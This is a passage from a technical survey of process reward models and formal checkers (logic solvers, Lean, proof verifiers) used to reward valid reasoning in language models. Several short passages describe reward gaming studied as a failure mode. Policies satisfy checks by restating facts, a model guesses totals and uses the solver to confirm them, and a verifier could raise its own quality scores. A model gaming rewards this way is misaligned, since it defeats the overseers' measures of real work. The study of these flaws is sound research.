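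Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM by *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. With up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the PRM's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers, and the PRM's lead over both grew with N. On 234 questions from newer exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. These results led many researchers to conclude that step labels were worth having, though they are now mainly of historical interest because current models solve most such problems without this help.

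That comparison was confounded because the ORM had trained on different solutions and about ten times as many of them. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using their large PRM in place of the annotators. They trained three sets of small reward models on the same solutions. One set used step labels from the large PRM, another used whole-solution labels from the large PRM, and the third used whole-solution labels from an answer check. Step labels worked best. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat the answer check, which the team attributed to solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels thus seem to help both by locating mistakes and by exposing those that a correct final answer hides.

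Both experiments graded the chosen solution only by its final answer. The team did not measure how often its steps were valid, and did not train a policy against the PRM.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, and the labelled solutions soon stop resembling those that newer models write. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with repeated sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a 7-billion-parameter model finish it eight times. The *soft label* for the step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way.

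In Wang and colleagues' tests, the resulting PRM chose better solutions than an ORM did. Given 256 solutions to each MATH problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it picked a correct one 47.0% of the time, against 45.3% for the ORM. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. The researchers attribute this partly to their dataset being four times as large, and partly to PRM800K containing GPT-4's solutions, while their tests used solutions from open models.

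They checked the labels themselves on only 160 steps, all from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, hard labels agreed with human judgment 86% of the time. More samples normally give a better estimate, but agreement fell with more continuations because of what the labels estimate.

### Valid steps and promising steps

Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. This forecast can differ sharply from a judgment of whether the step is valid.

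In one competition problem, a step makes an unusual but valid substitution that leaves some difficult algebra, and the model that writes the continuations gets through it in only one of eight attempts. In another problem, about a hall with seven rows of eight chairs and ten spare ones, a step reads "7 × 8 = 54". Six of eight continuations then write "56 + 10 = 66" without mentioning the mistake, and the other two carry the 54 forward.

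| Step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Label for validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid but difficult to continue | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid but silently repaired | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

A PRM trained on the soft labels learns to score the false multiplication six times as high as the valid substitution. No threshold can correct this, since any threshold that rejects the multiplication also rejects the substitution. Hard labels correctly mark the substitution as valid, but they also mark the multiplication as valid.

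Hard labels also depend on luck and on the number of samples. If the true success rate after the substitution is one in eight, there is a 34% chance that all eight continuations fail and the valid step gets a 0. With 64 continuations, that risk almost disappears. But an invalid step that later text repairs only 5% of the time has a 34% chance of getting a 1 with eight continuations and a 96% chance with 64. Extra samples therefore make both valid and invalid steps more likely to get a 1. This fits the decline that Wang and colleagues saw, which they too suspected was due to false positives.

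Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reserve the name PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts eventual success a *value model*. Many papers use "PRM" for both. A value model can help decide which of several half-finished solutions should get more computation. It makes sense to multiply the probabilities that individual steps are correct, but not forecasts of success, because each forecast already takes the whole solution so far into account. In the Qwen team's tests, the last step's score was the best way to rate a whole solution when the PRM was trained on labels derived from continuations, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model.

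A repaired mistake is awkward even for a PRM that aims at validity, because the solution may be in good order again two lines later. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model this directly. For each step, their PRM estimates a probability of breaking a sound derivation and a probability of repairing a broken one. If vₜ is the probability that no error remains unresolved after step t, then

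vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

Suppose "7 × 8 = 54" has a break probability of 0.9, and the next line, which corrects it to 56, has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.02. Starting from 1, the score drops to 0.10 and then recovers to 0.82. The false line keeps its low score without ruining the score of the whole solution. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so the dataset provides almost no information about repairs, and the model has to learn about them mainly from final outcomes.

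### Comparing the sources of labels

*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether a model can find mistakes. It consists of solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the much harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. They counted mathematical slips, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications as errors, so the benchmark covers more than logical validity. A model must identify the exact step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

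Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The judge's labels and the larger set of continuation labels were for the same solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
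| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for training a model to find mistakes, even with the least data. Continuation labels were weaker on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's continuations beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of correct ones, compared with 35.7% and 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. It rejected more than half of the correct solutions, as one would expect of a model that confuses difficult steps with wrong ones.

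Best-of-8 selection ranks the PRMs differently. The one trained on the larger set of continuation labels comes first, but a simple majority vote (66.2%) beats all four. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute these results to the test, which checks only final answers. Their policy often reached right answers through faulty steps, especially on harder problems, and a PRM that rejects such solutions loses points. The earlier finding that Math-Shepherd's labels beat PRM800K's may have the same problem, since it also came from best-of-N selection.

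A stronger language model can act as a judge and label steps quickly, but the PRM may learn the judge's errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions where the judge and the continuations located the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. With this filter they built PRMs that scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had helped label the data. The two sources of labels probably make different mistakes, so requiring them to agree removes many of both. Hard labels also worked clearly better than soft ones on the filtered data. For steps written in a formal language, a formal checker can supply the labels instead.

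**Final answers alone.** Jia and colleagues train on nothing except whether each solution's final answer was right. Their PRM estimates, after each step, the probability pₜ that the solution already contains an error. A pooling formula combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

prediction = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

Training compares the prediction with the outcome. The constant α controls how much the most suspicious step dominates the prediction. For step estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.40, while the formula gives 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.87, close to the maximum, when α is 0.2. Using the maximum would follow the weakest-link principle most literally, but a PRM trained this way degenerated into an ORM that gave meaningful estimates only at the final step.

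The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method without human step labels in the comparison reached 38.1, and one that derives step rewards from a language model's own probabilities reached 32.5. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the four ProcessBench sets, which gives their method a slight advantage there. They also acknowledge that flawed positives violate its central assumption that a right answer means a solution without errors. In another experiment, they counted a solution as correct only if PRM800K's step labels marked all its steps correct. Trained on these whole-solution labels, the method nearly matched a PRM trained on the step labels themselves. Flawed positives may therefore do more harm than the lack of step labels, although the two experiments used different base models and data.

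Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or final answers. They take an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model, write a plus sign after each step of a solution up to some point and a minus sign after the next, and measure the probability the model assigns to those signs. They try different positions for the minus sign to find where the model rates an error most likely. The estimates improve when one prompt contains many marked solutions, because the earlier ones serve as examples. The PRM then learns to propose positions that have a high joint score. This score can become very high when every solution has the same label, regardless of where the errors are, so the team had to add a correction.

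The resulting PRM scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four parts of ProcessBench, while the same language model, judging each solution separately, scored between 26.6 and 49.8. In best-of-8 selection the PRM averaged 60.1%, and nine supervised PRMs averaged 60.0% to 60.8%. Given the Qwen team's criticism of that test, these similar scores are weak evidence of how well the PRM judges steps. The training solutions came from PRM800K. The method ignored its labels, but OpenAI had picked those solutions with the help of answer checks and a PRM trained on human judgments, so supervision may still have influenced the data.

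### How well current models find the first error

The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores for several of these systems, with the easiest and hardest sets shown separately.

| System | Source of its training signal | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | Final answers | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
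| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | No labels | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | A teacher's analyses, then reinforcement learning | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | Continuations and a judge that agree | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | No PRM training | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The newest model, GPRM (November 2026), does better than the larger Qwen PRM on Omni-MATH but worse on average. The comparison is uneven because GPRM is also given the steps that follow the one it is judging. In its developers' analysis, GPRM misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases when those later steps were hidden, compared with 15.7% when they were included. They attribute the difference to detours that look like mistakes at first but turn out well. Using later steps brings back some of the ambiguity about validity,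 since a step may be unjustified when it appears even if later text shows that it was right.

The bottom row shows a general reasoning model from 2024 that was not trained specifically to judge steps, and it outperforms every PRM in the table. PRMs remain in use largely because they are small and fast enough to score the many steps that a training run produces.

PRMs do worst on solutions that have the right answer but contain a wrong step, which is where step scores are needed most. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report that their 72-billion-parameter PRM found the error in 64.5% of them. A PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 1.2%. Four of the open PRMs they examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Since that step usually states the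 answer, these PRMs were working largely as outcome reward models.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test, with open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads and solutions by leading models. Its annotators marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. A valid inference from a false intermediate result therefore counts as an error, so the benchmark measures something closer to soundness than to validity. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the strongest PRMs score between 0.35 and 0.60 on this benchmark, using a balanced F1 measure for individual steps. ProcessBench uses a different scale, so we can't calculate the exact size of the drop, but scores this low leave room for many undetected errors in difficult proofs.

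Less is known about step supervision outside mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether the method carries over from mathematics, where errors are relatively clear-cut, to fields such as medicine or law. To help answer it, they assembled expert-annotated flawed solutions in mathematics, medicine, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. *LSR-Ben* (2026) does something similar for logical and scientific reasoning, giving an error type and a reason for each wrong step.

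### Too much credit for plausible steps

An F1 score does not distinguish a PRM that misses errors from one that flags too many correct steps as wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* using PRMBench, which scores a PRM separately on correct and wrong steps.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
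| Qwen PRM, 7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval, 7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM, 7B (writes a critique) | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM, 7B (writes a critique) | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The Qwen PRM, one of the best of its size on ProcessBench, accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps here. Agrawal and colleagues call this *over-credit* and describe it as common to PRMs of every kind. In their own results, however, GenPRM flags most wrong steps, though it also rejects nearly half of the correct ones. Writing a critique evidently does not determine how strictly a model judges steps.

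Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A solution that goes wrong at its sixth step supplies five correct steps and one incorrect one, so most steps can be correct even when most solutions fail. Cross-entropy makes the imbalance worse. If a step's wording gives no sign of whether it is correct, as with a fluent error, the loss is lowest when the PRM's score equals the share of correct steps in the data, about 0.73. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, every such step passes.

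Accepting a wrong step does more damage than rejecting a right one. Agrawal and colleagues show this for best-of-N selection with a reward model that simply accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and a the share of flawed solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, then as N grows, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

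p / (p + (1 − p)a)

With p at 0.3 and a at 0.5, the limit is 46%, however many solutions the policy generates. A reward model that never accepts a flawed solution but rejects half of the correct ones has no such limit and only needs more samples.

To reduce over-credit, Agrawal and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with one that compares a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution. The PRM learns to score the correct one higher, using the same formula that preference reward models use for pairs of responses. PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs, and the team creates many more by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early, as a wrong continuation. Starting from the Qwen PRM, the full method cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Adding the extra data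 while keeping cross-entropy reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%.

In the artificial examples, a step that comes too early may still follow from the premises, just as someone can see the root of an equation without writing out the algebra. Training the PRM to give such a step a low score teaches it to prefer orderly exposition as well as validity, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to write out steps it does not need.

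The same leniency may extend beyond mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models classify the individual actions of tool-using AI agents as helpful, neutral or harmful. Both models in its error analysis had the most trouble with neutral actions, and when they got one wrong, they frequently called it helpful.

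## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

A PRM only estimates whether a step is correct, and even good PRMs accept many wrong ones. If a response states a step's premises and conclusion in a formal language, a program can check the step exactly. A *logic solver* searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks a complete formal proof that a person or a model wrote. Most experiments that train language models with these tools use logic puzzles or competition mathematics, and models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

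### Searching for a counterexample

A step is valid if no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. A solver can test this by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a situation in which everything on the list is true. In symbols, the premises p₁ to pₙ entail the conclusion c exactly when

p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ∧ ¬c is unsatisfiable

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "unsatisfiable" means that no situation makes the whole formula true. Any situation the solver finds is a counterexample, and the step is invalid.

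In the rain puzzle, rain makes the street wet, a wet street means the match is cancelled, and the match was not cancelled. The table shows the test applied to both steps of each response, A and B.

| Step | Premises it uses | Negated conclusion | Can all of these be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the street was not wet | If wet, then cancelled; not cancelled | The street was wet | No, so the step is valid |
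| A2: it did not rain | If rain, then wet; not wet | It rained | No, so the step is valid |
| B1: if cancelled, then it rained | If rain, then wet; if wet, then cancelled | Cancelled without rain | Yes: a burst pipe wets the street |
| B2: it did not rain | If cancelled, then it rained; not cancelled | It rained | Yes: it rains and the match goes ahead |

This puzzle involves three yes-or-no facts, so a person could check all eight possible situations by hand. Statements about everyone or every number can involve infinitely many situations, and no program can decide all such cases. Solvers still do well on the problems in current training sets. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, ran two solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 31,588 steps that language models had written. Both solvers reached a verdict on every step except 654 that had unreadable formulas or similar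 faults, and they never disagreed. A third solver gave no verdict on 1,240 steps but otherwise agreed with Z3.

When the premises contradict each other, every conclusion passes the test, because no situation makes all the premises true. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* guards against this by also requiring each step to be consistent with the puzzle's clues.

As the first section showed, B's last step fails if the solver receives only the premises B uses, but passes if the solver receives all the original premises. A checker therefore needs a list of the statements each step relies on.

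### PROOF-R1: rewards for verified steps

PROOF-R1, a training method by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, requires the policy to write out this information. It trains on ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems that give every premise both in English and as a formula. The policy first reasons in free text and then writes a list of steps. Each step gives the premises or earlier steps it depends on, its conclusion as a formula, and one rule from a fixed set, such as *modus tollens*, which infers "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". The last entry in the list of steps selects an answer.

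The checker checks the listed steps in order. A step may use an earlier conclusion only if that conclusion passed, so a step that cites a failed step also fails, even if its own inference is valid. Each step receives one of four rewards.

| Reward | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | The step does not follow the required format |
| 0.1 | The format is right, but the conclusion does not follow from the cited premises |
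| 0.3 | The conclusion follows, but the step does not fit its stated rule or adds nothing to the proof |
| 1.0 | The step passes every check |

The rule check catches some steps that the solver alone would accept. For example, Response B could cite "the match was not cancelled" as the premise for "if the match was cancelled, it rained". This step follows in standard logic and passes the unsatisfiability test, but none of the listed rules has that form, so it should earn 0.3.

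To assign credit for the answer, the checker works backwards from the final entry and collects the steps it depends on. A step outside this set gets no credit for a right answer, even if the step is valid. For a supporting step, the advantage is

3 × (step reward − b) + answer advantage

where b is a running average of recent rewards for steps that name the same rule, limited to between 0.3 and 0.7. In the group of three responses from the first section, A and B both had an answer advantage of +0.71. With b at its starting value of 0.5, each of A's steps gets +2.21 and each of B's gets −0.49. Training on answers alone would have reinforced both responses equally.

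This formula can still reinforce a fallacy, because it gives answer credit to every step the answer cites, whether or not the step passed. If B were the only one of eight rollouts with the right answer, its answer advantage would be +2.65 and its faulty steps would end up at +1.45. The implementation has further controls on credit that may change such cases.

If every step supporting the answer passes, the premises entail the answer, because each step uses only the premises or conclusions the checker has already verified. This guarantee assumes that the formulas mean the same as the English sentences, that the premises are consistent, and that the software works.

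The table shows results on the hardest ProverQA problems.

| Model | Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Answers only | 23.5% | 48.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | PROOF-R1 | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Answers only | 90.3% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | PROOF-R1 | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

The stronger model already got most answers right, so most of its improvement is in the proofs. The last two columns are measured per step, not per proof. If each step independently had a 90.2% chance of passing, a ten-step proof would pass in full only 36% of the time. Failures probably cluster, because one bad step invalidates the steps that cite it, so the true share is likely higher.

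The weaker model's large gain in accuracy may partly reflect a poor baseline. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* reports 91.3% accuracy after training the same 7-billion-parameter model on answers alone. Both papers used hard ProverQA problems, but this one left out questions whose correct answer is "uncertain" and trained the model differently, so their figures are not comparable.

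Zhang, Mao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the step rewards, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's steps that fit their rule fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. Giving answer credit to all steps instead of only the supporting ones reduced that share to 85.7% and lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.6%. The step rewards account for most of the improvement in the proofs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the updates from step rewards and from answer credit partly opposed each other, especially in the later layers.

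The gains carried over to 51 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. The share of steps that follow logically rose from 64.5% for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model to 82.6%, and it rose about as much for steps that used rules absent from the training data. Accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%. Training with verification took only about 3% longer than training on answers alone.

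PROOF-R1 does not check the free text before the list of steps. It applies the advantage only to the tokens of the listed steps, so the reward does not directly train the policy to reason validly in the free text or to list steps that reflect that reasoning.

### One reward for the whole response

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* describes PRoSFI, a method that uses a similar list of steps but gives the whole response a single reward. A right answer earns 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

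In the rain puzzle, A would earn 1.0, B 0.3 and C, the agreeable wrong answer, 0.1. Their advantages would be about +1.38, −0.43 and −0.95. This reward distinguishes a bad argument for the right answer from a wrong answer, which the worst-step process reward in the first section did not. But it treats one bad step among ten the same as ten bad steps, and the valid steps in a response with one bad step get the same advantage as the invalid one.

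The researchers first tried having the 7-billion-parameter model write a Lean proof for each of its steps. Only 13.8% of its responses to hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs Lean accepted were mostly single calls to a general-purpose command and had little to do with the written reasoning. In PRoSFI, the policy therefore writes only formal statements, and separate software checks whether they follow.

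With PRoSFI, accuracy on the hard problems was 93.0%, close to the 91.3% from training on answers alone. As rated by a language model, 76.1% of responses with PRoSFI had both a right answer and sound reasoning, compared with 22.0% with answer-only training. On a set of still harder problems, the figures were 56.1% and 11.9%. According to the paper, even a response with the full reward may contain unsound reasoning, because the formal statements may not cover the whole argument.

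Zhang, Mao and colleagues reimplemented PRoSFI, whose code was not public, and compared it with PROOF-R1 under the same conditions. On the hard problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's steps fit their rule 73.3% of the time with rewards for answers alone, 84.9% with PRoSFI and 90.2% with PROOF-R1. PRoSFI, which gives a single reward for the whole response, therefore achieved about two-thirds of PROOF-R1's improvement over answer-only rewards.

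LogicReward, another recent method, uses preference pairs instead of live rewards. According to Zhang, Mao and colleagues, the policy and GPT-4o generate pairs of responses before training, and the policy then learns from them by supervised learning. This avoids running a checker during training, but the policy gets no feedback on new kinds of mistakes it starts to make.

### Rewarding progress as well as validity

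A policy can satisfy a validity check without getting closer to a solution, for example by repeating what it has already established. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* addresses this problem with a method called SPRING. The paper tests SPRING mainly on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house. The policy translates the clues into formulas, alternates explanations with formal statements, and gives a solution.

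A valid step is *novel* if the clues are needed to derive it, the earlier steps do not already entail it, and it does not merely restate a clue. In the rain puzzle, "the street was not wet" is novel the first time and redundant the second. The reward is

0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × answer + (0.5 + 0.5 × answer) × (0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradictions)

"Parsed" records whether the solver can read the formulas, and "consistency" records whether the steps are compatible with the final solution. The last product applies only if the translated clues can all be true together. If every term ranges from 0 to 1, ideal steps with a right answer earn 1.55. Good steps cannot fully make up for a wrong answer, since ideal steps with a wrong answer earn 0.60, while a right answer with no credit for its steps earns up to 0.85.

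On ZebraLogic, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward solved 54.0% of the puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the best version trained on answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.9% and 70.9%.

Removing the novelty term cut the smaller model's score to 19.3%, far below its score when trained on answers alone. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of puzzles with the full reward and 61.4% without the novelty term, but removing the contradiction penalty as well raised this to 66.1%. The penalty seems to have done harm when there was no reward for progress. With the penalty but no novelty term, the model's failed attempts averaged 49 steps and 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps, compared with 9 steps and 0.5 contradictions per 100 with the full reward. The paper suggests that the penalty discouraged bad steps without guiding the policy towards useful ones.

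### Checks during reasoning and checks against known facts

A model can also call a solver while it is still reasoning and use the result to correct itself. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to add formal checks to correct solutions. It trained smaller models to imitate the checked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, with up to four rounds of checking per response. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks of logic, mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems in ordinary language alone.

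Little of this gap can come from a process reward. The reinforcement learning reward covers format, tool use, answer length and the final answer, but not the solver's results for individual steps. Most of the gap already existed after the imitation stage, when the averages were 49.8% and 36.3%. The model with formal checks could also run calculations, and an existing model of the same size that used code for mathematics averaged 49.4%.

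Cao and colleagues initially required a formal check after every part of the reasoning, which hurt performance in mathematics. The model would guess a total and use the solver to confirm it instead of computing the sum. Results improved when the model could calculate directly and choose when to use the solver.

For some tasks, a program can check steps without a logic solver. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, propose *verifiable process reward models* for structured reasoning, which extend verifiable rewards from outcomes to steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design in which the policy learns to write its reasoning in a fixed format, and a program extracts claims and compares them with known facts about the problem. The reward combines these results with the accuracy of the final answer and adjusts the weight of each kind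 of claim based on the policy's current performance. Sound reasoning requires both true claims, which this comparison tests, and valid inferences from one claim to another, which a logic solver tests.

### Using Lean to train a judge of ordinary proofs

Proof assistants can check far longer and deeper arguments than these puzzles require. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Lean checks the proof itself, but people need to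 confirm that the final statement expresses the right claim and that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

Most proofs, however, are written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train a judge for such proofs. For each theorem, a Claude model writes a numbered proof that pairs each sentence with matching Lean code. The model does not see Lean's output, so it cannot repair its mistakes. Steps before the first Lean failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later steps count as incorrect. The judge then learns to predict these labels from the ordinary-language sentences alone.

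A step can fail in Lean even when its mathematics is correct. A second model reads the error messages, tries once to repair faulty syntax, and classifies the remaining failures. To test this classification, the researchers had another Claude model review failed steps without seeing their labels. In four categories related to how the step was written in Lean, such as applying a rewrite in the wrong direction, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps mathematically sound. The researchers removed all proofs whose first failure was in one of these categories, leaving 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

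Many of the remaining negative labels may be wrong. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, the reviewer judged 13 of 30 failed steps to be sound. No human checked the reviewer's judgments, so it may have missed errors.

The labels were useful despite this noise. The table compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two trained versions received the same number of updates.

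| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's own test: proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| ProcessBench: F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first test comes from the same process as the training data, which favours the Lean version. The Lean version also showed a clear gain on Hard2Verify, which is independent. On ProcessBench, the version trained on human labels did better. That benchmark's solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and its annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity, whereas Lean's labels are stricter.

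In a more practical test, the judge chose one of 16 proofs for each olympiad problem. Its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K version and 32.4% for random selection. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not use the judge as a reward to train a proof-writing model, so its effect on such a model is unknown.

### Where formal checks fall short

**Translation.** A formal checker tests formulas, which may not mean the same as the sentences they represent. Suppose the rain puzzle included the premise "the match is cancelled only if the street is wet", and the policy translated it as "if the street is wet, the match is cancelled". A solver would then accept the step from "not cancelled" to "not wet". The original sentence doesn't support this step, because it allows a match to go ahead on a wet street.

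PROOF-R1 and PRoSFI largely avoid this problem because ProverQA supplies the formulas along with the English premises. Ordinary questions come without formulas. In SPRING, the policy translates the clues itself, and the solver checks that the translation has no contradictions and leads to a single answer. This check can catch a missing or contradictory clue, but not a wrong translation that meets both conditions.

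Translation can also make sound steps look wrong, as the LeanPRM audit showed. Cao and colleagues report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in responses with correct answers and 52.4% of those in responses with wrong answers. Some of the disproved steps may have been sound but mistranslated, so these figures are uncertain estimates of how often models reason badly.

A checker that tests only validity gives the full reward to a valid argument from a false premise. PROOF-R1 would give response A the same reward even if its premise were false because matches often went ahead on wet streets. This does not matter in a puzzle, but in medicine or law people often disagree about the premises rather than what follows from them.

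Much everyday reasoning is not deductive and aims at probable conclusions. A doctor who infers flu from a fever, a cough and a local outbreak may be reasoning well, but the patient could have another illness. The solver would find that counterexample and reject the step, just as it would reject a wild guess. Adding the premise "anyone with these symptoms during an outbreak has flu" would make the step valid, but that premise is false. A premise about probabilities could be true, but someone would have to supply the probabilities, and the solver could not check whether they were right.

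Zhang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and meaning that depends on context. A reward for reasoning that has these features needs a judge that can read ordinary language.

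## Grading whole proofs written in ordinary language

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof instead of an answer. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the conclusion is already in the question, so the reward must depend on the argument itself. Step-level judges and Lean-based supervision can partly assess the argument, but a proof can omit a case even if every step is valid. Most of the evidence below comes from competition mathematics, and some of the models are much larger than those in earlier sections.

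### A verifier and a check on the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones. DeepSeek's alternative, released in November 2025, starts with a *verifier*, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and grades the proof without seeing a reference solution. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

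To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the expert's grade, s′ is the verifier's, and "format" is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward has the same weakness as an answer checker. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 gets full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. The experts therefore also graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The reports' average quality score on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less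 accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *AdvancedMathBench*, using undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. They trained one verifier by scoring only its verdicts, and another by scoring how well both its verdicts and its reasons matched an expert's analysis. In a small test on 94 held-out proofs, the verifier scored on both rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, a modest gain over the other's 67.3%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones.

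The same team found that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in a set of 888. When it also had to locate and explain the error properly, its score fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked an adequate reason.

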